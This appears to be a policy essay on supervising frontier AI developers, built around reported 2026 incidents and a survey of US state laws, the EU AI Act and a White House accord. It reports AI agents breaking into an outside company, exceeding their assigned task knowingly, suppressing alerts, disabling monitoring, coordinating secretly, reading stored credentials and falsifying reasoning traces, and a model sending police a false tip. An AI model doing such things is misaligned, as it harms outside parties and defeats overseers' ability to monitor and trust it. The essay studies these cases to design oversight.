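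A faster review would still need a pass mark. An approving agency has to say yes or no, so the lack of a settled measure is more of a problem for it than for a supervisor, who can keep asking questions. A developer could also give a model new tools a week after its approval. Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), who argued in the Wall Street Journal for bank-style supervision of AI laboratories, described banks as "too dynamic for one-time approval", which is at least as true of AI.

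Supervision and approval overlap in practice. Wills counts aviation safety and drug safety as examples of supervision, because officials in those fields also oversee companies that know more than they do. Approval can also depend on a company's own processes. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX. The regulator relied on Boeing to do its own checks, and two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. An official who approved the aircraft on that basis would have needed to know how well Boeing's checks worked.

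By September 2026 Amodei was citing banking too. He proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies, though without a bank supervisor's legal powers. These evaluators could complement his aviation-style tests. A pre-release test might catch a model that can help someone make a pathogen, but it would come too late if the company's engineers had already been using the model for two months.

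## What would a supervisor examine inside an AI company?

Wills proposes making supervision a condition of training frontier models. A developer that refused to hand over a document would then be breaking that condition, so officials could ask for it without first having to suspect a crime or persuade a judge.

The developer would send regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results, and officials could follow up on anything that worried them. They should also be able to interview engineers without their managers present, because a manager may have stopped an engineer's warning from going further.

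If officials found a serious risk, Wills would let them delay a release, require changes to a model, order the company to undo a deployment, or revoke its licence. They could also influence who gets a new model first. For example, a model very good at finding flaws in software might go to hospitals and power companies some weeks before the public, to give them time to repair their systems.

These powers would have to cover internal deployment, which can be hard to undo. By July 23, 2026, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the Hugging Face breach. On July 29 the company found and shut down another version, according to its August technical report. An official who orders a withdrawal needs a reliable list of every copy, and the company may not have one.

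### Eight processes and how they fail

A supervisor can't read everything at a developer with thousands of staff. Her best method is probably to compare two records of the same event kept by different people or different machines.

A supervisor might begin with risk assessment, the company's account of what could go wrong with a model and how likely it is. She would request the assessment, its earlier drafts and the raw test results, including runs that staff threw away. An assessment that covers only the danger to customers after release is a bad sign, because tests can also cause harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that needed its own risk assessment. Some safeguards were off so that staff could measure what the models could do.

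Before engineers use a new model internally, somebody should approve it and decide which systems it can reach. The official would ask for a list of every model in use, with the approver, date and permissions for each, and check it against records of what the company's computers were running. If a model was running on May 3 and its approval is dated May 20, the approval was a formality. The official should also check whether each model's actual permissions match the list. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester whom the AI evaluation organisation METR placed inside Anthropic found that models there had broad permissions and that some cloud jobs ran outside the company's monitoring, but also that the models were very bad at key parts of exploiting such weaknesses.

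For a release decision, the supervisor would want the memo the executive signed, the analyses behind it, any written objections and the pass mark the company had set beforehand. She would mainly check whether the company changed the pass mark after seeing the results. Silicon Valley Bank did something similar when it changed an assumption in its model after exceeding its own limit on interest-rate risk.

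Once people are using a model, the company has to watch for misuse and for bad behaviour by the model. A supervisor could ask how many alerts the monitoring tools raised last month, how many a person read and how long that took. She would also want a separate log that the models cannot access. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If the separate log shows 900 sessions and the monitoring tool recorded only 860, the company has to explain why 40 are missing.

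Model weights and algorithmic secrets, such as a new training method, need different kinds of protection. Weights are very large files, so a company can watch for anyone copying them, but an engineer can memorize a training method and leave with it. A supervisor would request a list of the people and software with access to each, the log of who used that access, and the results of staged break-ins. If an engineer changed teams in January and could still copy the weights in June, the supervisor would know that nobody reviews the list. The list has to include software because AI agents can take secrets too. Axios reported that in July, OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, including credentials from its security-monitoring tool.

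Staff vetting is easier to check. For each sensitive job, the company would list when the holder's background check finished and when their access began. Officials rarely need to know what a check found, so the company could replace names with numbers. Giving a contractor access three weeks before his check finished would be a clear failure. But vetting can't identify an employee who turns against the company two years later, so officials would still need the access logs.

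To examine incident escalation, the official would request the full list of incidents, including those that staff closed as harmless, and follow a sample from first sighting to closure. Suppose she picks 20 and finds that staff closed 12 without telling anyone outside their team. Most of the 12 may have been trivial, but if three involved the same odd behaviour, described in different words, the company has missed a pattern because nobody saw all three.

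OpenAI has since set a goal for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the staff on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause whatever caused it. A supervisor could check both times against the timestamps, although a company that pauses quickly may still restart too soon.

The supervisor would examine board oversight last, because she needs to know what happened before she can judge what directors heard about it. She would compare board papers and minutes with the safety team's original reports and interview directors separately. It would be a bad sign if a director had learned of a serious incident from the newspapers. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. When OpenAI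 announced the breach in July, it promised to go through its findings with both groups after its review. A supervisor would also have asked when the committee first heard about the warnings in May and June.

### Feeds, reports, notices and examinations

Officials would need some of this information every minute and some of it once a year. Bank supervisors already collect figures frequently and examine banks closely from time to time, and an AI supervisor could do much the same.

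| Source of information | Example | Timing | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated feed | Which models are running, on how much computing power, and whether monitoring is on | Continuous | Covers only what somebody thought to measure |
| Regular report | Training under way, test results, counts of alerts and incidents, changes in access | Monthly or quarterly | Arrives too late for a fast-moving problem |
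| Event notice | An agent under test reaches a system it has no permission to use | Within hours or days | Depends on staff recognising the event |
| Deep examination | Several weeks on how one company approves internal deployment | Yearly, or after an incident | Covers few subjects |

Automated feeds take little effort to review because software can check them, but they work only for information in a standard form. A feed could show that monitoring was off for an hour, but an official would have to talk to someone to find out why.

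Event notices are probably the most valuable of the four and the hardest to define. Under a narrow definition, companies will leave out strange behaviour that has not yet done harm, but under a broad one, officials will receive hundreds of notices and read few of them. OpenAI is writing its own triggers for internal escalation, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. A supervisor could start from a list like that and require a notice whenever an event reached a certain severity. The company might then be tempted to understate the severity of events, so officials would have to regrade a sample themselves.

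### Reasoning traces, logs and weights

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and these reasoning traces can reveal things that a record of actions would not. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts connected with the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, then joined in anyway. This affects the remedy, because a model that misunderstands its limits may only need clearer instructions, while one that recognises the limits and ignores them needs different training.

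Traces aren't fully reliable. METR found small falsifications by the agents in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, so a supervisor would have to check traces against logs that the agents could not alter.

Output logs record a model's responses to users, so they are good evidence about misuse. They also contain customers' private conversations, so the company should strip out identifying details before officials see them. An official might ask for a week of conversations in which a filter for biological weapons had blocked the answer. She would also need some unblocked conversations to find what the filter missed.

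A model that refuses to help make a pathogen may lack the knowledge, or its safeguards may be stopping it from sharing what it knows. Officials need a version without safeguards to find out which. That version is more dangerous to handle, as OpenAI discovered, so a supervisor running its own tests would need containment at least as strong as the company should have had.

Direct access to the weights would let experts study what happens inside a model, without relying on its behavior. The methods are still immature, and supervisors could do most of their work without them for now. As the methods improve, companies will presumably cite such studies as evidence that a model is safe, and supervisors will want to repeat the studies.

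The Hugging Face case suggests that supervisors would sometimes find it useful to examine a company's training methods, even though these are among its most valuable secrets. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for exploiting their environment, according to Axios. The Decoder reports that METR thinks investigators of such an incident should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and accepts that a full investigation might take weeks or months. Officials could learn a good deal from records of what a training run rewarded, without seeing the code that made the training efficient.

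### Keeping the secrets on the premises

Spies would target supervisors, so the most sensitive material should stay at the developer's offices. Officials might receive alert counts on government computers, but read reasoning traces on a company machine and test the model weights only in a secure room.

METR has shown that this is practical. Its three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to provide a more complete set of transcripts. There was so much to read that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. This used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A government team would face the same volume of material and need a budget for computing as well as salaries.

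METR had no legal powers, and OpenAI set the terms. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs from METR's scope. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the basic terms of the engagement. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings, but admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. A supervisor with a right of entry would not need another invitation and could have made OpenAI's own response the main subject of its inquiry.

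AI companies have already accepted substantial outside access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning for a report on risks inside the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. These examples make it harder to argue that all outside access is too dangerous, although a company can choose evaluators it trusts and may not trust the government's.

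Leaving records on the company's machines would also let the company or one of its models alter them before the next visit. To detect this, officials could take away a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if the file changed. There is no comparable safeguard for what officials remember. Someone who examined OpenAI in the spring and Anthropic in the summer would know the weak points of both.

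### Who knew what before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's technical report gives an unusually full account of what its staff knew before the company announced the breach on July 21.

| Date in 2026 | Who at OpenAI | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team | Saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | On-call response staff | Traced an alert to agents using the message board and advised that the test could continue |
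| July 5 and 6 | Incident responders | Found that agents had taken control of a shared software service, took it offline and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | Staff running the tests | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| July 17 | Staff who had learned of Hugging Face's announcement | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 and 20 | Security staff | Traced a new alert to a test and then linked it to the attack |

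The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, but when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on July 17, it did not know that its own agents were responsible. The row for July 5 and 6 is the most revealing. Other staff had known about the message board for weeks by then, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of it or of how much the agents' communication mattered.

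A supervisor would probably have had her best chance to prevent the attack on July 6. Agents under test had taken over a service inside OpenAI, and any sensible incident-reporting rule would have required the company to tell her. She would naturally have asked whether any staff had seen agents do something similar, and two other groups had. If she had kept the tests paused until OpenAI answered, this particular attack would probably not have happened, because METR traces it to test runs that began on July 7.

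The supervisor might also have let the tests resume. Responders could have truthfully told her that they had rebuilt the service and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Nobody at the company knew about the flaw that the agents exploited next, and she would not have known either. In May she might have heard nothing, since the team that noticed the agents may not have considered it an incident.

A supervisor could have helped more reliably before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was already monitoring reasoning traces, but mainly when its staff used models for coding, and much less in research. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A supervisor could have spotted the gap in monitoring by comparing a list of what the company was running with a list of what it was monitoring, even if she didn't understand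 the agents. It is less certain that she would have insisted on closing the gap, because nothing had yet gone wrong.

A horizontal review might have strengthened her case. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. A supervisor who had learned of one such case early enough could have warned the other companies in confidence.

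### California's lawsuit

Since there was no supervisor, officials had to collect the facts after the attack. In early August, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The states had to request the company's records by letter (The Next Web, *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*). California announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16, four months after the attack.

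California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It adds that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

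A count of incidents is the most useful figure for judging supervision. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 cases of agents under test escaping its control but told investigators of more than 80. The two counts may use different definitions. But a supervisor who received an honest count every month would have known the larger number without a subpoena, and could have asked why it was rising or falling.

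California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. The court could count violations in other ways, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. California has also requested an order that would make the company change its practices, which is the part of the case closest to supervision. A supervisor could have required similar changes in July without proving that OpenAI had broken the law. But OpenAI can contest California's claims in open court, and a judge may reject them. Confidential supervision would give OpenAI less protection against an official who was wrong.

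The lawsuit also gives companies a reason to record and disclose fewer incidents, since the state is using OpenAI's admission of 80 incidents against it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme, and punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting. Lawmakers would have to draft the protection narrowly. It could stop prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence, but leave the company liable for the underlying conduct if other evidence proved it.

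Kolt and Brass also propose that a voluntary scheme remove the developer's name from potentially damaging reports. This would help when a supervisor shares lessons with the industry, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company was involved.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, writing on the form, "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources. Anthropic took more than two months to discover it (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026) and told the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

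Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes other cases where its models acted on real websites. In most of them, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

The police heard about the tip 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, so fewer than 20 days can have passed between the discovery and the call to the police. A rule that gave companies three days to report would have shortened only that last period, because Anthropic couldn't have reported the tip before it knew about it.

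A supervisor would almost certainly have missed the tip too. It was one message on one website, and an automated feed of every form a model filled in would be far too large for anyone to read. But she could have asked in advance which evaluations gave models live internet access, and who checked what the models sent to outsiders. After the incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A supervisor might have asked for tighter limits sooner, particularly if she had already seen similar trouble at another developer.

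Even so, she might have examined the wrong model. Fortune identified the model as Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model much less capable than the company's best. Officials who worry about catastrophes will concentrate on the most capable models, and a law that covered only those would give them no power to ask about this one. A law that imposed duties on the whole company would give them that power, but somebody would still have to think of asking about this model.

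### The release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI found the problem through its own process and stopped a valuable product without an order from a supervisor.

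It did so under unusual pressure, though. OpenAI was already delaying Astra in August while it re-evaluated its safety practices after the breach, and several states were asking questions. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the same test results would have stopped the release a year earlier. A supervisor with older release memos could have compared the decisions. She could also have asked other developers, in confidence, whether they would have released a model with similar results.

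A supervisor would have had no reason to overrule OpenAI in September, but she would still have had questions later. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. She would have wanted to know whether the new model had passed the same tests with the same pass mark. She would also have asked what happened to the old model, GPT-6.1 Astra, since a company can use a model it has decided not to sell. If OpenAI's engineers had gone on using it to write code, the company would have been trusting its own systems to a model it had withheld from customers.

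## What do existing laws and agreements already require?

No American law on frontier AI gives officials a standing right to ask what OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra after it withheld the model from customers. But California's SB 53 does require the largest developers to send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Of three state laws on frontier AI, only SB 53 is already in force. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages from the same day.

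### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's hybrid trigger, with revenue as an extra filter. Revenue from companies under common control also counts, so a developer can't avoid these duties by splitting into smaller companies. But a developer that had raised $5 billion from investors but had no revenue would not be "large", however powerful its models.

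A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is a policy on how it tests for severe risks and responds to any it finds. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. A supervisor would examine much the same processes. But the company only has to describe its approach to each subject, and the law sets no standard for how good that approach must be. For example, a framework could comply even if it told staff to report a worrying behaviour only when it appeared in at least 5 per cent of test runs.

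With each new model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The developer must tell the office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

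Few events count as critical safety incidents. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophes, and a catastrophe means serious harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach could probably have qualified only under this deception provision. The agents were being tested on hacking rather than deception, which favours reporting. But OpenAI would have decided, at least at first, whether the agents had deceived it and whether the episode made a catastrophe more likely.

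The law's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the whistleblower monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the whistleblower accuses. A safety researcher whose manager told her to drop a result could use these rules, but a product engineer who noticed the same behaviour would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

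Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the safety rules, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a single penalty would cost it less than a day's revenue.

SB 53 is therefore more a disclosure law than a supervisory one. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives, but the law gives it no power to demand the underlying documents, interview staff or order changes.

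The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws in its caption, rather than SB 53. SB 53 may still matter, because the unfair-competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, even an official with a subpoena may wait months for the kind of information a bank examiner could get by asking.

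### New York gives the job to a financial regulator

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and in March 2026 signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. However, the wording of the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) is slightly more demanding because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees will depend on the state's general labour law.

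The largest difference is speed. New York will give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. By July 6, 2026, OpenAI's responders had found the agents' takeover of its shared software service. If OpenAI had treated the takeover as a critical safety incident that day, California's rule would have required a report by July 21, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. New York's would have required one by July 9, two days before the attack began. An official who read that report promptly could have asked OpenAI whether it was safe to continue the tests, although neither law would have let her stop them.

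Reports will go to a new office in the New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. That description fits the rulemaking authority, because the office can consider requiring more reports, including information after an incident, if it decides that this would improve safety and transparency. It could therefore require considerably more information without new legislation.

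Its enforcement powers are narrower. Large developers must file a statement with the office, listing their main owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without one. This is weaker than a licence, since the act doesn't let the office reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement. If a developer fails to meet safety reporting requirements or breaches its own framework, the attorney general must go to court to get a penalty, which is capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

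The department's background in finance may also help it share reports with other states. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan is particularly concerned about models that developers run internally with fewer safeguards than their public ones. The RAISE Act lets the office pass incident reports and summaries of internal risks to other governmental entities at its discretion. California's more restrictive law lets officials pass on incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but doesn't mention summaries of internal risks.

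Sharing would help a state with no frontier AI law, which might otherwise learn about an incident from the news. It would also put sensitive material in more places. New York exempts what it shares from its own public-records law, but that exemption doesn't bind other states, so each recipient would need its own protections.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois became the third state to pass such a law on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it goes significantly further than the other two because it requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The whistleblower rules start in 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

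The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes away. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority. An auditor could find, for example, that a head of safety is responsible for approving internal deployments but has never been able to delay one.

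The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The law forbids either to have a financial interest in the other and bars payments that depend on the result, but an auditor may still want to be rehired the next year. The state also sees less than the auditor does. The developer must publish the audit report and send it to the state within 30 days of receiving it, but can first redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

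| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 |
| Trigger | Model above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
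| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### The European Union's stronger powers

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more ways to act than the American states' laws do, and its computing threshold is a tenth of theirs. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the computers that hold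 it.

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and must prove its compliance another way.

The safety chapter requires a signatory to set out in advance how much risk it will accept from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. It may not go ahead with a model that exceeds those limits. Before release, it must send the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. At least once a year, it must also review whether its framework is adequate and, separately, whether staff have followed it. The deadline for a first report on a serious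 incident varies with the harm. A signatory has two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. It can now require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Commission's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. For this evaluation, it can demand access to the model and its source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue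 could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

This comes closer to supervision in Wills's sense than any of the state laws. The Act doesn't require the AI Office to announce its requests for information, so outsiders may not know how many it has made since August. But the Office has no team inside each company, and it's unclear how far its powers extend to internal deployment. The Act's preamble says that the duties should not apply to a model a company uses purely for internal processes, if these aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A signatory's framework may still cover the development of a model the signatory plans to sell, but a company could keep a very capable model to itself for months before deciding whether to sell it.

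### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. It fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

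- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

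The list looks like the three lines of defence in a bank, with an outside auditor and directors added, but it leaves out the second line, the independent risk managers who can refuse a trader. The accord's internal team checks whether controls work, which is an auditor's job. Nobody in the four layers has the specific task of telling research staff that they can't deploy a model. The accord doesn't clearly ask for such a person, though a company could include one among its internal controls, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that somebody there could say no.

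The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The text leaves open whether the measures will later become law. For now, if an outside auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the board committee would have to decide what to do, and the accord would give no official a right to find out.

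### Subpoenas and withheld releases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, has been seeking some of the information that a supervisor would. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had demanded records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies from both companies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

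The FTC is relying on its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, which is not specific to AI. The ban on deception gives companies a reason to keep their public promises, perhaps including those in the accord. But it doesn't make them promise much, and a company that openly admitted to weak safeguards would not be breaking it. The ban on unfair practices could go further, because in 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC use it against the hotel group Wyndham over poor data security. The agency would have to show that a practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the practice's benefits. This would be hard to show for a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

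Other federal officials have intervened directly in model releases. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at hacking, and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Its later blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, says that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria.

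ARI is campaigning for a statute, so it has a reason to stress the disorder. But if its account is right, officials already exercise one of the strongest powers Wills proposes, without the legal limits he wants. A developer can't prepare for a test whose criteria it doesn't know, and outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped a release because the model was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

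### Does any law require adequate safety?

ARI claims that "no law on the books" requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks of frontier AI adequately. To test this claim, the table shows whether each instrument requires a developer to have a process, to follow it and to ensure that it is adequate.

| Instrument | Must a process exist? | Must the company follow it? | Must it be adequate? |
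|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Illinois's law, fully from 2028 | Yes | Yes, with a yearly audit | No, though the auditor assesses internal controls |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| White House Accord | Yes, but voluntary | Yes, but voluntary | Controls should work, but the accord sets no standard |
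| FTC's consumer powers | No | Only if breaking a promise deceives consumers | Possibly, if weak safeguards are an unfair practice |
| Federal vetting of releases | No | No | Officials judge the model by criteria they have not specified |

ARI is right about the three state laws. Each penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, but none lets an official reject a framework for being too weak. ARI's claim is wrong if it also covers Europe, where the AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, explicitly requires adequate cybersecurity, and lets officials order a company to do more. Europe hasn't solved the measurement problem, though. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how often a model may switch off its own monitoring before the risk becomes unacceptable, so developers judge this first and the AI Office can challenge their judgement.

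The claim also omits general American law. California argues in its nuisance case that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate to protect the public, whatever its framework contained. If the state wins, the judgment could in effect set a minimum standard. But the judgment would come long after the attack, and other developers would have to guess how far it applied to different models and dangers.

ARI also complains that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its own commitments over the past two years. Its paper gives no examples, but the public record broadly supports the claim. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any change and to keep its protections stronger than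 the competitor's. In February 2026, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

"Worked around" describes Google's case better. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies promised to be open about their safety testing. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, and published the model's safety documentation only about three weeks later.

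Some of these changes may have been reasonable. A company that stops alone while its competitors continue may do little for safety, and a policy from 2023 could easily be wrong about the models of 2026. SB 53 allows such changes whether or not the reasons are good. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification does not need an official's approval. A company could apparently lower its standard, release a model under the new standard the next day, and publish its justification four weeks later.

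## Who should do the supervising?

Under California's law, a developer can weaken its safety framework without outside approval. If lawmakers wanted an outsider to judge the new version, they would have to decide who. Wills proposes a government agency with its own examiners. By late 2026 three other candidates had prominent backers. One is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its member companies under a government agency's oversight. Another is a team of embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer. The third is a private auditor who checks developers against a public standard.

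Proposals differ in their details, but a typical version of each would work like this:

| Supervisor | Who appoints and pays it? | What may it see? | What may it publish? | What may it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | The government appoints it; taxpayers or developers pay | Almost anything | Formal orders and overall figures, if it follows banking practice | Training, internal use or release |
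| Body modelled on FINRA | A board of public and industry members runs it; developers pay | Whatever its rules oblige members to show | Its rules and penalties | Members' releases, if the law makes membership compulsory |
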